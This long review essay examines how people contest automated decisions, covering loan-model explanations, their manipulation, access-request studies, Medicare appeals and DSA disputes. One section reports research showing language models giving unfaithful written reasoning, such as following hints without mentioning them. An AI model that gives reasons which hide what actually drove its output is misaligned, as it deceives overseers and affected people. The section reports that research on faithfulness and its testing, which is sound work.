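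In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, a single feature *x* runs from 0 to 1, an applicant's true chance of repaying equals *x*, and the bank lends when its model estimates that chance at above 0.5. The model is faulty and gives an estimate of 2*x* for applicants with *x* below 0.5. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused, which is correct because her true chance is 0.2. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that 0.26 would have been enough, since the estimate would then be 0.52. This reveals a real error, but the error is that the bank would lend to someone at 0.26, whose true chance of repaying is only 0.26.

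Feature weights prove even less. If LIME shows that more income lowers the estimate, the estimate may well be off for people like her, but the bank could still be making the right decision about every one of them. The weight might even be justified, for instance because very high incomes sometimes go with irregular self-employment.

This is frustrating for the applicant, but an error in or near their case matters to anyone responsible for the whole model. A regulator who learns that asking for 38 more turns a refusal into an approval can investigate without knowing which of the two answers is wrong. This is weak evidence, though, since most models make errors somewhere, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out.

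### Three better grounds

Under one proposal, three kinds of evidence could justify overturning a decision: errors in the data, disagreement among equally good models, and information the model did not use.

Suppose both missed payments on the woman's file belong to someone with the same name. With the correct record, her estimate rises from 60 to 70, and the bank should lend. It can hardly object without casting doubt on its own model. But if only one payment were wrong, her estimate would rise to 65 and the refusal would stand. She therefore needs to see both her data and the model's estimate using the corrected data. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting applicants try a limited number of alternative inputs.

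Disagreement among models arises because training involves arbitrary choices. If the bank trained its model again on the same data with a different random starting point, it might get one that was just as accurate overall but gave her a different estimate. Suppose it trains ten such models, and six put her below the threshold while four put her above it. If the right decision is to lend, six of the ten are wrong. If the right decision is to refuse, four are. Unless the bank has a good reason to trust the model it picked over the others, the chance that it decided wrongly is at least 40 percent. In general,

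P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share of models that would lend, share that would refuse).

This is a weaker ground than bad data. Most of the models would still refuse her, so the result supports careful human review more than automatic reversal. The method can also miss faults that the models share. If all ten learned from the same unrepresentative records to mark down people who had recently moved, they might all refuse her, and the formula would give a lower bound of zero.

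For the third ground, suppose she brings records, which the model doesn't use, showing that she has paid her rent on time for six years. If 75 percent of people with her features and such a record repay, the refusal was right given the data the model used but wrong given all the evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the predictions make the best possible use of it. But the bank has probably never measured how rent records relate to repayment, so nobody can supply the 75 percent figure and she has to persuade a loan officer.

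How a successful challenge affects other applicants depends on its grounds. Removing a namesake's missed payments mostly helps the applicant who complained. Disagreement among the models affects anyone close to the threshold, and it could lead the bank to have a person review all such cases. If enough applicants submitted rent records, the bank might add rent to the model.

Freiesleben and colleagues think people arguably have rights to all three kinds of evidence under the GDPR. An applicant can certainly see her own data, and where Article 22 gives her the right to express her point of view, she could use it to submit the rent records. A right to have the bank train nine more models is harder to find in the text, and the CJEU required nothing like it in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training more models could be expensive and that letting applicants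 query a model could expose business secrets.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

So far the bank has been trying to help. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers what happens when it isn't, since a rejected applicant may use the explanation against the bank. Without lying, the bank can tell her about the €9,000 and not mention the move. It can also change the group that SHAP compares her with. Suppose people who recently moved have the same average income and missed payments as everyone else.

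| Feature | Points below the average applicant | Points below the average recent mover |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 5 | 5 |
| Recent move | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 15 |

Both columns are arithmetically correct and describe the same model. In the second, the penalty for moving has disappeared.

Bordt and colleagues found many opportunities for such choices. In the German credit data, which record 20 features per person, a common type of model had more than 100 counterfactuals for each individual. For one person in a set of income data, four methods gave markedly different accounts of which features mattered. In another test, two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently depending on which model the researchers used.

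They conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so an explanation can be checked only for consistency with the model. They advise outside examiners to ignore the explanations and test the system directly, for example by comparing its results for different groups. That is good advice for a regulator who can run the system, but a loan applicant can't run it and may have only the explanation.

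Later research has examined whether an auditor could at least catch a company choosing its explanations selectively. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as cherry-picked if it isn't the best available by the company's own criterion. In the paper's fictional example, a lender called Bob says he prefers explanations that change as few features as possible. He tells Alice that she would have got a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that being a man would have been enough.

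Hinns and colleagues find that even an auditor with full access to the explanation procedure will often be unable to detect manipulation, because honest explanations already vary so much. The person providing the explanation can also look at the possible explanations before announcing the criterion for choosing one. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to detect manipulation afterwards.

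*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion about audits. It reports a proof that a company can make an unfair model look fair, even when outsiders can see all its predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations produced after the fact and doesn't inspect the model. This research shows that companies could mislead auditors, but it provides little evidence of how often they try.

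### Enough evidence to start a review

An explanation may justify reviewing a decision without proving that the decision was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review. They think the lower standard is the right one for contesting a decision, and some counterfactuals meet it. A rejected job applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she had been white may need little other evidence to contest the rejection. This is true even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got her the interview.

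Freiesleben and colleagues looked for decisions that were wrong by the decision-maker's own standards and set discrimination aside, while Huang and Grote consider discrimination the clearest case in which a counterfactual helps. Their conclusions therefore conflict less than they first appear to.

The applicant still has to receive the right counterfactual. Changing only her race or only her sex might not alter the result, even though changing both would. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test every combination of changes. For *k* features that each have two values, that takes 2^*k* − 1 tests, which is three for two features and 31 for five.

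Even the right counterfactual sometimes needs support from other evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who was rejected for low-skilled service jobs, which led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. If he learned that a better test result would have got him an interview, this would help him only if he could also show that his illness had lowered his result and was irrelevant to the work. Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient tool for dealing with wrong data, since a bank can simply show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

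Huang and Grote's main proposal is to let applicants ask a limited number of what-if questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. They limit the number because enough answers could reveal other people's data or allow someone to reconstruct the model, a risk that *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) also raises. Case workers would cost money too, and Huang and Grote leave open how much is tolerable.

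With such a right, the woman who suspects that her move counted against her could ask about it directly, and the bank couldn't answer about her income instead. She would learn that her estimate would have been 70 if she hadn't moved. That wouldn't prove the refusal wrong, since people who have just moved might repay less often. But it would be a good reason to ask the bank for its evidence, and the answer would matter to every applicant who had recently moved. In fire alarm oversight, a complainant only has to provide a good reason to investigate, provided that somebody then does.

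### Reasons written by a language model

The loan models discussed so far turn a table of data into a score. A language model can read a whole application and write a paragraph of reasons for refusing it, but those reasons may not be what produced the recommendation. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it describes what actually produced the output. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) identifies two common failures: the text may include considerations that played no part, or leave out some that did.

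One way to test an explanation for omissions is to add a hint to the question and see whether the model's answer follows it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. A colleague's note in a loan file that the applicant "seems risky" might work like such a hint.

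Other researchers tamper with the reasoning. They cut it short, insert mistakes or replace it with meaningless filler, and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the text probably wasn't needed to produce the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that such tests found larger models generally more faithful, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports more evidence of unfaithful reasoning in larger models. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to whether its reasoning is faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also describes 2026 research in which models went on producing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

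Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem before answering. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that found three of these models substantially more faithful than ordinary models, although it used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. Reasoning also tends to be more faithful when a model needs to write it out to get the answer. That may not apply to a simple loan application, where a model could reach a recommendation without the written steps.

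The written reasons at least contain a claim that someone can check. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be self-consistent, describes changing the factors that the reasoning presented as decisive and running the model again. If the text cites two missed payments and the recommendation stays the same without them, they weren't decisive. A regulator or the bank could run this test, but an applicant who has only the letter couldn't.

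Passing such a test would still not settle the matter. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) calls explanations "useful traces, not certificates" and treats whether an explanation actually caused a decision as an open problem.

### What a partial explanation is good for

CK's case is a good argument for explanations, even poor ones. The bureau's account was incomplete and may have been false. But because she had it, a court could see that a very good score didn't fit with a refusal over €10 a month. The court couldn't have seen this contradiction if the bureau had been free to send nothing.

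Partial explanations also let people catch wrong data without any sophisticated method. An applicant who sees two missed payments that aren't hers will notice the error at once, while an auditor studying the model might never find it.

The duty to explain can also affect a company before anyone asks. Since the CJEU doesn't accept complexity as an excuse, a bank has to be able to describe what its model does with people's data. If it can't, it may have to switch to a simpler model. Bordt and colleagues expect explanations of simple models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested this. Switching would help everyone the bank scores, including people who never ask for an explanation.

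Critics object that this holds software to a higher standard than human decision-makers, who often can't fully explain their decisions either. A reasonable answer, which Bordt and colleagues also mention, is that these systems operate at a larger scale. A hidden bias in software can affect tens of thousands of decisions, whereas a loan officer with the same bias affects only the files she handles.

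The defence is weaker where nobody checks the explanation, because a company can then satisfy the duty with plausible wording and leave its model unchanged. Even after CK won a final court decision, the Vienna city authority accepted the explanation that the court had found inadequate.

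## What happens when people ask for their data or for reasons?

CK had help from a court and an expert, and still struggled to get a useful explanation. Most people have only an email address to write to and a legal deadline for the reply. Researchers have tested how well such requests work by sending real ones, or finding volunteers to send them, and recording the replies. In most of these tests, people asked for a copy of their personal data. In far fewer, they asked how software had reached a decision, and most of those tests concerned the price of home insurance.

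### How insurers explained a price

In the first insurance test, reported in *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance* (Dexe, Ledendal and Franke, 2020), customers asked seven Swedish companies, which together held 90 to 95 percent of the country's home insurance market, how their premiums were calculated. Each company got one request between December 2018 and March 2019, citing the GDPR's right to "meaningful information" about automated decisions. There was no official model answer, so the researchers noted which pricing factors each reply named, whether it described how those factors affected the price, and what it told the customer about procedure and legal grounds.

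The insurers' replies took between two hours and two and a half months. Three of the seven insurers gave no information about the basics of how the insurance worked, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, a review of GDPR research by Li, Li and colleagues (2023). A better reply explained that young customers and people in high-risk areas might pay more, and that years without a claim might lower the price. No reply covered everything the researchers looked for. Dexe and colleagues thought at least three replies had probably come too late to satisfy the GDPR, though they later described only one as a clear breach.

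The team then repeated the test with colleagues in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Poland, which brought the total to 26 insurers, including the original seven. All but two answered. Two Danish companies listed the customer details they had used and the exact discounts they had applied. Three of the four Dutch companies gave no such specifics and cited business confidentiality.

Several insurers replied that they weren't making automated decisions. One Finnish company wrote that a price is an offer, not a decision. Another said that an employee made the final decision, and a Polish insurer called its software's role "auxiliary". The customers couldn't check these claims. They may not have had a right to an explanation, since a home insurance premium might not affect someone seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. The GDPR's language versions also differ on whether companies must explain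 decisions outside that article. Some insurers may therefore have told customers more than the law required.

Even the helpful replies could leave out something as obvious as a policy's maximum payout, which would seem to matter a good deal to its price. In every country except Denmark, at most two insurers mentioned it.

A German test in spring 2021 involved 12 policyholders, none of whom reported having used the right before. Researchers watched them look for the correct address, gave them a template letter and went through the replies with them. Ten of the 11 insurers answered, nine of them within a month. One sent a consent form for advertising. Another received two customers' requests and answered them differently. The best reply set out the pricing factors with figures and percentages, so the customer could see which ones mattered most. The remaining insurer never answered, and its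 customer learned by phone two months later that no employee read the mailbox for its published privacy address.

### News sites, a bank and the missing evidence on AI

Li and colleagues also report a test by Maria Mitjans Serveto, who sent explanation requests to the providers of 43 news recommender systems, which choose stories for readers. Many sent standard automated replies, so she measured how long providers took to send any other reply. About 42 percent did so within 19 days, but 21 percent still hadn't after two months. More than half needed a reminder, and 13 percent needed more than four. Because the figures include any reply that wasn't a standard automated one, a provider could count as responsive while explaining very little.

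noyb's *Swedbank refuses transparency in automatic interest calculation* describes a higher-stakes case, in which a Swedish bank would not explain how its software calculated interest. Household debt in Sweden is around €42,000 per person. This is one case publicised by a campaign group, so it doesn't show how often banks refuse.

The insurance and news tests suggest that people who ask for reasons usually get a reply, though often a vague one. The tests don't show how companies explain decisions made with current AI. Home insurers have long set prices with fairly conventional statistics, and those interviewed around the time of the tests made little use of AI. None of the volunteers was challenging a refused loan or a rejected job application. All the requests came before the CJEU's 2025 ruling in CK's case, which set a clearer standard for explanations. The researchers never saw the pricing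 models, so they couldn't tell whether even the most detailed replies were true.

### Seven large online services

The evidence on access requests is much better. Li and colleagues found that researchers have studied the right of access more than all the GDPR's other individual rights combined, although the studies use methods too different to yield one overall success rate. A table in *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025) shows that in earlier tests under European law, between 55 and 93 percent of the websites, apps and tracking companies contacted sent a response.

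Websites can reply to a request for data without granting access. In one of those tests, researchers wrote to 109 websites they had visited, identifying themselves only by their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Of these sites, 57 percent replied, but none granted the request.

Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, examined what a successful request produces. They tested Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and WhatsApp using the accounts of two long-time customers. They required a working request process and a complete, correct and understandable file, with no sign that the service was keeping more data than it needed. No service met all of these requirements.

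Amazon sent one user 15,906 files in 212 folders, with no main page to navigate them. WhatsApp sent six web pages and an index, which were easy to read. Microsoft's process failed repeatedly, partly because login codes never arrived, and only one of the two users got a file, which lacked even the account's registration data.

The researchers also compared the responses from November 2023 with ones from November 2018, the year the GDPR took effect. Most services supplied more data in 2023, partly because they had launched new products. But Amazon's 2023 response contained 44 new files with information from 2018 or before, including a record of films watched in 2014. Apple's also included new files with old data. Pöhn and Gruschka conclude that both companies had left data out in 2018, which the users could see only because they asked again five years later.

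The access files sometimes included guesses about users, which is about as much as such files show of an AI system's work. LinkedIn had inferred details such as gender or date of birth, and one man's shopping profile at Amazon included "female" and "shoes". He could see that "female" was wrong, but the file didn't show how Amazon had made the guess or what effect it had.

### Data brokers in California

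Data brokers collect and sell information about people who are not their customers. They are useful to study because California makes them register, so researchers can contact nearly all the registered brokers instead of a few well-known companies. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets residents ask a broker for their data, tell it to delete the data, or opt out of having the data sold or shared.

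For the 2025 study, one researcher sent access requests to 454 of the 543 brokers on the register. Most of the others were duplicate entries or had broken websites or contact details. Brokers had 45 days to send the data or confirm they had none, and just over half did so in time. Another 195, or 43 percent, never answered, although 69 of them had acknowledged the request.

Only 22 brokers supplied any data. Most of the others that responded said they had none on the researcher, which may well have been true. People don't know which brokers hold their data, so they have to ask all of them to find out.

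A follow-up study, *Let My Data Go* (van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues, 2026), tested the other two rights with invented people. The researchers sent 322 deletion requests in one false name and 358 opt-out requests in another. They counted a deletion request as answered only if the broker reported the result, which happened for 97 requests. Other brokers may have treated the "request received" page on their website as an answer. Because the people didn't exist, brokers should have found no data, but about 2.5 percent of the brokers contacted reported deleting some. Three brokers began sending marketing emails to the invented people, which the law forbids.

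Brokers might have recognised the names as fake and ignored them, so the study can't show how reliably brokers delete real people's records. It does show that a message confirming deletion is poor evidence that a broker deleted anything.

### Few people ask to see their data

California also requires brokers to publish how many requests they receive. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) collected the 2024 figures from the websites of all 522 brokers then registered. Only 9 percent published everything the law requires, and 45 percent published no counts at all. For each type of request, the table covers only the brokers that reported it.

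| Request | Mean per broker | Median per broker |
|---|---|---|
| Show me what data you collect | 377 | 10 |
| Tell me what you sell or share | 24 | 2 |
| Limit your use of my sensitive data | 1,452 | 0 |
| Delete my data | 39,740 | 7,037 |
| Stop selling or sharing my data | 429,132 | 30,265 |

By these averages, brokers receive about 105 deletion requests and more than 1,100 opt-outs for every request to see what they collect. The ratios are lower in the state register. Van Kempen and colleagues added up its most recent figures and found 4 million access requests, 58 million deletion requests and 99 million opt-outs, or about 15 deletion requests and 25 opt-outs per access request.

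The two sources are hard to reconcile. The website figures imply only about 100,000 requests to see collected data, a fortieth of the register's total. A few large brokers that reported to the state but not on their websites could explain much of the gap, though neither study establishes this. Even by the register's count, access requests are only about 2.5 percent of the three types of request combined.

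These figures count requests, and one person can account for many of them. Paid services such as DeleteMe send deletion and opt-out requests to many brokers for each customer. A free industry tool does the same for opt-outs, and the brokers it covers reported 58 percent more opt-outs on average than the others. The figures therefore exaggerate how much more popular deletion and opting out are among individuals.

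A lack of opportunity doesn't seem to explain the difference. In a sample of 250 brokers, weighted to represent the whole register, Gueorguieva and colleagues found that 92 percent let people ask what data they collect, slightly more than the share that offered deletion. Most people probably just want a broker to leave them alone, which is sensible. But a deletion request gives them no evidence about what the broker was doing, and any mistake in their record may disappear before anyone has seen it.

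California has made deletion easier with DROP, a state website where residents can send one deletion or opt-out request to every registered data broker. Brokers had to begin processing these requests in August 2026, and as of mid-November it was too early to know how well they were complying. DROP doesn't handle access requests, so people who want to see their data must still contact each broker separately.

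Brokers are also an unusual case, because most people have no dealings with them and little reason to contact them. Someone whose bank has turned her down has much more reason to ask for her file, and the Californian figures don't measure how often people in her position do so.

### Proving who you are

Organisations need to check the identity of people who request personal data, or they will eventually send it to an impostor. Li and colleagues describe security research in which weak identity checks let people obtain someone else's data through access requests. However, checking is difficult for a company that has never dealt with the person asking.

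In the 2025 broker study, 45 of the 454 companies asked for sensitive proof, such as a Social Security number, a government ID, a signature or a selfie. Six received the researcher's full Social Security number, but only two of them completed the request. The other four now had the number, though the law forbids them to use it for anything else. Some brokers wanted the advertising identifier from the researcher's phone, which iPhone owners need a separate app to find. One form required a grocery store's frequent-shopper number but accepted only an email address in that field.

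The law forbids brokers from demanding proof of identity for an opt-out, because wrongly stopping a sale does little harm. It also forbids them from demanding it for a request to limit the use of sensitive data. Gueorguieva and colleagues estimate that 37 percent of brokers still require it for at least one of these requests. They also found that 43 percent make people submit separate forms for different rights, even when the forms ask for the same details. One opt-out involved eight consecutive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs.

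In the 2025 study, 71.5 percent of requests sent by online form got a response, compared with 42.4 percent of those sent by email, although the forms took slightly longer to complete and asked for more personal details. A broker that has built a form has probably also assigned someone to handle the requests, but it can easily publish an email address that nobody monitors.

### Checking the answer

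People who receive their file can spot a wrong address or someone else's debt, but not a missing record they never knew existed. Pöhn and Gruschka could show that Microsoft's file was incomplete, because it lacked data that every account must have, but they couldn't prove that any other company's file was complete. Privacy policies were little help. Facebook's mentions data such as mouse movements and nearby devices, some of which the researchers couldn't find in the files. Facebook might have withheld the missing data or never collected it from these two users.

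Researchers have checked whether replies to access requests are complete by creating the data themselves. Van Kempen and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which a team used Android apps under false identities, so it knew some of what the apps had collected, and then sent access requests to 109 developers. About 81 percent replied, but the replies left out many types of data.

A loan applicant can't set up a test like that with her own credit history. People who make requests together, as Uber and Ola drivers have done, can at least compare their files. Explanations are harder to check than files, because checking an explanation requires access to the model as well as the data.

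### Who sent the requests

An ordinary person writing once, in her own words, would probably get worse results than these. Most of the people who made the requests were researchers or their acquaintances. The Swedish volunteers mostly worked at a research institute, and two computer science students spent about 45 hours between them on the deletion and opt-out requests in the 2026 broker study. Many of the requests cited the relevant law. In some tests, such as those of the news sites and the German insurers, the sender followed up after getting no proper answer.

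The opposite may be true in some cases. Someone in a dispute with her bank has more at stake than a researcher does, and the bank knows she might sue. She also has to write to only one or two companies, not hundreds. The students took under five minutes per deletion request, so sending one is not a heavy burden.

Starting a request may be the harder part. Some of the German policyholders searched an insurer's website for several minutes before finding the right link, even though they had agreed to take part in a study and had a researcher beside them. One customer, whose insurer explained her rights only in a PDF several pages long, complained that so much clicking and searching put her off. Outside a study, people who give up at that point never send a request, so they aren't counted as failures in any of the response rates.

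## How many wrong decisions are contested, and how many are corrected?

An applicant refused by a bank benefits from seeing her file or the bank's reasons only if she challenges the refusal and wins. Some people drop out at each step, and these losses compound.

### From 5,000 errors to 150 corrections

The share of wrong decisions that challenges correct is

share corrected = share noticed × share contested × share upheld.

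Here, a decision is "noticed" when the affected person realises it may be wrong. "Contested" is the share of those people who challenge the decision, and "upheld" is the share of their challenges that succeed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank's software makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 5,000 of them wrong. Half of the people it wrongs notice (2,500), a tenth of those contest the decision (250), and reviewers uphold 60 percent of the challenges (150). The bank therefore corrects 3 percent of the errors.

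Even if better reviewers upheld every one of these challenges, they would correct only 250 errors, or 5 percent. If half of the people who noticed an error contested it, instead of a tenth, the existing reviewers would correct 750, or 15 percent, provided the additional challenges succeeded as often as the others.

The 150 successful challenges might be enough for oversight if someone read them together. If the bank treats each one as an isolated mistake, it will make about 5,000 errors again next year.

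### Refused care under Medicare Advantage

Organisations can count challenges and their results, but not the people who never noticed an error. The figures for American health insurance are unusually complete. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In 2024, private insurers covered 33 million of these people through Medicare Advantage. These insurers usually require advance approval, called prior authorization, for expensive care such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay.

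The health policy research group KFF reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Only 11.5 percent of the refusals were appealed, but 80.7 percent of the appeals succeeded at least partly. That comes to about 380,000 reversals, or 9.3 percent of all refusals.

The figures cover all refusals, many of which may have had nothing to do with AI. They are still informative because patients are fairly well placed to appeal. A patient knows about the refusal and has a doctor who thought the care necessary. A job applicant whom software has ranked too low usually has neither advantage, so applicants probably challenge decisions even less often.

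### The refusals nobody appealed

People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate among the other 3.6 million refusals may be lower than the roughly 80 percent among those appealed. The next table shows how much the results depend on this unknown rate. It assumes that every refusal reversed on appeal was wrong and every refusal upheld was right.

| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong (assumed) | Wrong refusals in total | Share of them that appeals corrected |
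|---|---|---|
| 0% | 380,000 | 100% |
| 10% | 740,000 | 51% |
| 40% | 1.8 million | 21% |
| 80.7% | 3.3 million | 11.5% |

All four rows fit the published figures equally well. Appeals might have corrected nearly every error or only about one in nine.

Even the first assumption is doubtful, because KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the care. In those cases, the insurer may have been right to refuse based on the information it had, and the appeal succeeded because someone sent the missing documents.

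A low appeal rate does not reliably mean that only the strongest cases are appealed. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, 1.5 percent of refusals for certain medical equipment led to an appeal in 2022, and 63.9 percent of those appeals succeeded. For non-emergency ambulance transport, 19.6 percent led to an appeal, and only 26.3 percent of those succeeded. The lower appeal rate went with the higher success rate there, but among the private insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate in 2024, at 1.6 percent, and the lowest success rate, at 51 percent.

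A high reversal rate can also occur when the error rate is low. In the invented bank example, suppose another 250 people contest decisions that were correct, and the reviewers rightly reject all of these challenges. The bank would then report reversing 150 of 500 contested decisions, or 30 percent, although only 5 percent of all its decisions were wrong. To learn the error rate among people who don't contest their decisions, someone has to review a random sample of their cases.

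### The "90 percent error rate" of nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, has made this confusion widely known. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with a database of about six million others. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

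According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, the complaint alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. If both figures are right, appeals reversed fewer than two denials in every thousand. News stories and social media posts often call the 90 percent figure the tool's error rate, but it covers only appealed denials and is very weak evidence of how many of the others were wrong.

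Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm, denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need, Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. German borrowers had the same dispute over the role of SCHUFA's scores, and here too the company holds the evidence.

The families sued in November 2023. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed several of their claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to hand over documents about how the tool works, what it was for and how an internal AI review board supervised it. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's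 denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

But the court didn't consider the tool's data, rules or source code relevant to a claim for breach of contract, so UnitedHealth can withhold them. The plaintiffs may therefore be able to prove that software replaced the doctors but never get to test whether its predictions were accurate.

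The case is still far from trial. In May, an *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may now be later, because a further *Scheduling Order* (2026) on 1 September extended one deadline for expert evidence and directed the parties to propose other extensions.

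### Winning against a platform that ignores the result

Social media users in Europe contest far more decisions than American patients do. The EU's Digital Services Act lets them complain to a platform when it removes a post, suspends an account or leaves up something they reported. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions this way in the law's first two years, and that platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, about 30 percent. Software makes many of the original decisions, but these figures don't separate them from decisions by human moderators.

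Fifty million corrections is a large number for an individual right. Complaining takes users almost no effort, and someone whose account has vanished is almost certain to notice. But the 30 percent figure has the same limitation as the Medicare figure, because users who didn't complain may have had better or worse cases than those who did.

Users can also go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of closed cases, according to European Commission figures in Creatives Unite's *DSA*. Caseloads have grown quickly since. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that one body alone made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026.

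| Result at Appeals Centre Europe | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Platform's decision overturned after review | 1,714 |
| Platform's decision confirmed after review | 1,193 |
| User wins by default because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |

Users won 59 percent of the disputes in which reviewers saw the content. The figure rises to 88 percent with default wins, which show that the platform didn't cooperate but don't establish whether its decision was right. Users with suspended accounts fared worst. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned 35 percent of those. It says frustrated users write in every week.

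A successful challenge corrects a decision only if the company carries out the ruling, which adds a step to the attrition formula. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't get consistent information about whether platforms carry out its decisions. User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, does track this. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that 69 percent of complainants got what they had asked for at TikTok, compared with fewer than 7 percent at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. If these rates replaced the 60 percent in the invented bank example, 250 challenges would produce about 170 corrections at a company like TikTok and at most 17 at one like Meta.

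Several of the article's authors work for User Rights and the others work for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so both groups gain if the system grows. But the figures aren't flattering to the system, which makes them easier to believe. They matter a good deal because Facebook and Instagram account for about four-fifths of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe.

Dispute bodies can at least show a platform where its errors are concentrated. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 70 percent of the cases it reviewed where they had left up posts reported as hate speech, and in 65 percent of those where they had removed posts under their rules on restricted goods. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such patterns to adjust their automated systems or retrain moderators, but they give no example of a platform that has done so.

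### Who appeals

The Medicare data can't show whether richer, better educated or healthier patients appeal more often, because insurers report totals for each government contract rather than data on individual patients. The dispute bodies publish figures by country and type of complaint. Belgium had the most eligible disputes per person at Appeals Centre Europe, whose forms are available in only seven languages, including Dutch and French.

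Better evidence comes from research on who gives up when claiming a benefit becomes harder. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), the economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied closures of the American Social Security offices that help people apply for disability benefits. After a closure, the number of people receiving the benefits in the surrounding area fell by 16 percent. The effects were largest for people with little education and for those with moderately severe conditions. The study covered first applications, not appeals, but appeals also involve forms, deadlines and medical records, so similar people probably drop out.

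If some groups are less likely than others to appeal wrong decisions, appeals are an unequal remedy and also give a distorted picture of the system. A model that makes most of its mistakes about people with little schooling could draw fewer appeals than one that makes half as many mistakes about lawyers. Poor health might make an appeal more or less likely, since a very sick patient has more to gain from an appeal but less energy to write one.

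### What the reviewer adds

When someone contests a decision under the GDPR, the quality of the human review depends on the reviewer, and Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that the affected person has no influence over who that is. The AI Act goes somewhat further for high-risk systems by requiring that human overseers have competence, training and authority. Levitina wants organisations to assess how well their reviewers perform, because reviewers can trust software too much, distrust it without good reason or bring their own biases.

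Experiments give some grounds for that worry. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online volunteers to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Volunteers who saw a risk score did worse than the score alone, and they couldn't tell how accurate they or the score were. They also used the score in ways that raised their predictions of risk for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. However, the volunteers were not judges and had no defendant in front of them.

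In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and argued more broadly that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies can do harm by legitimising faulty systems. An agency can adopt software it would otherwise struggle to defend, because a human is supposed to catch the errors, and it can blame that human when something goes wrong.

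Newer studies suggest that people don't always defer to computers. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, regardless of its source. The civil servants didn't do this, perhaps because a recent national scandal over discriminatory software had made them more careful.

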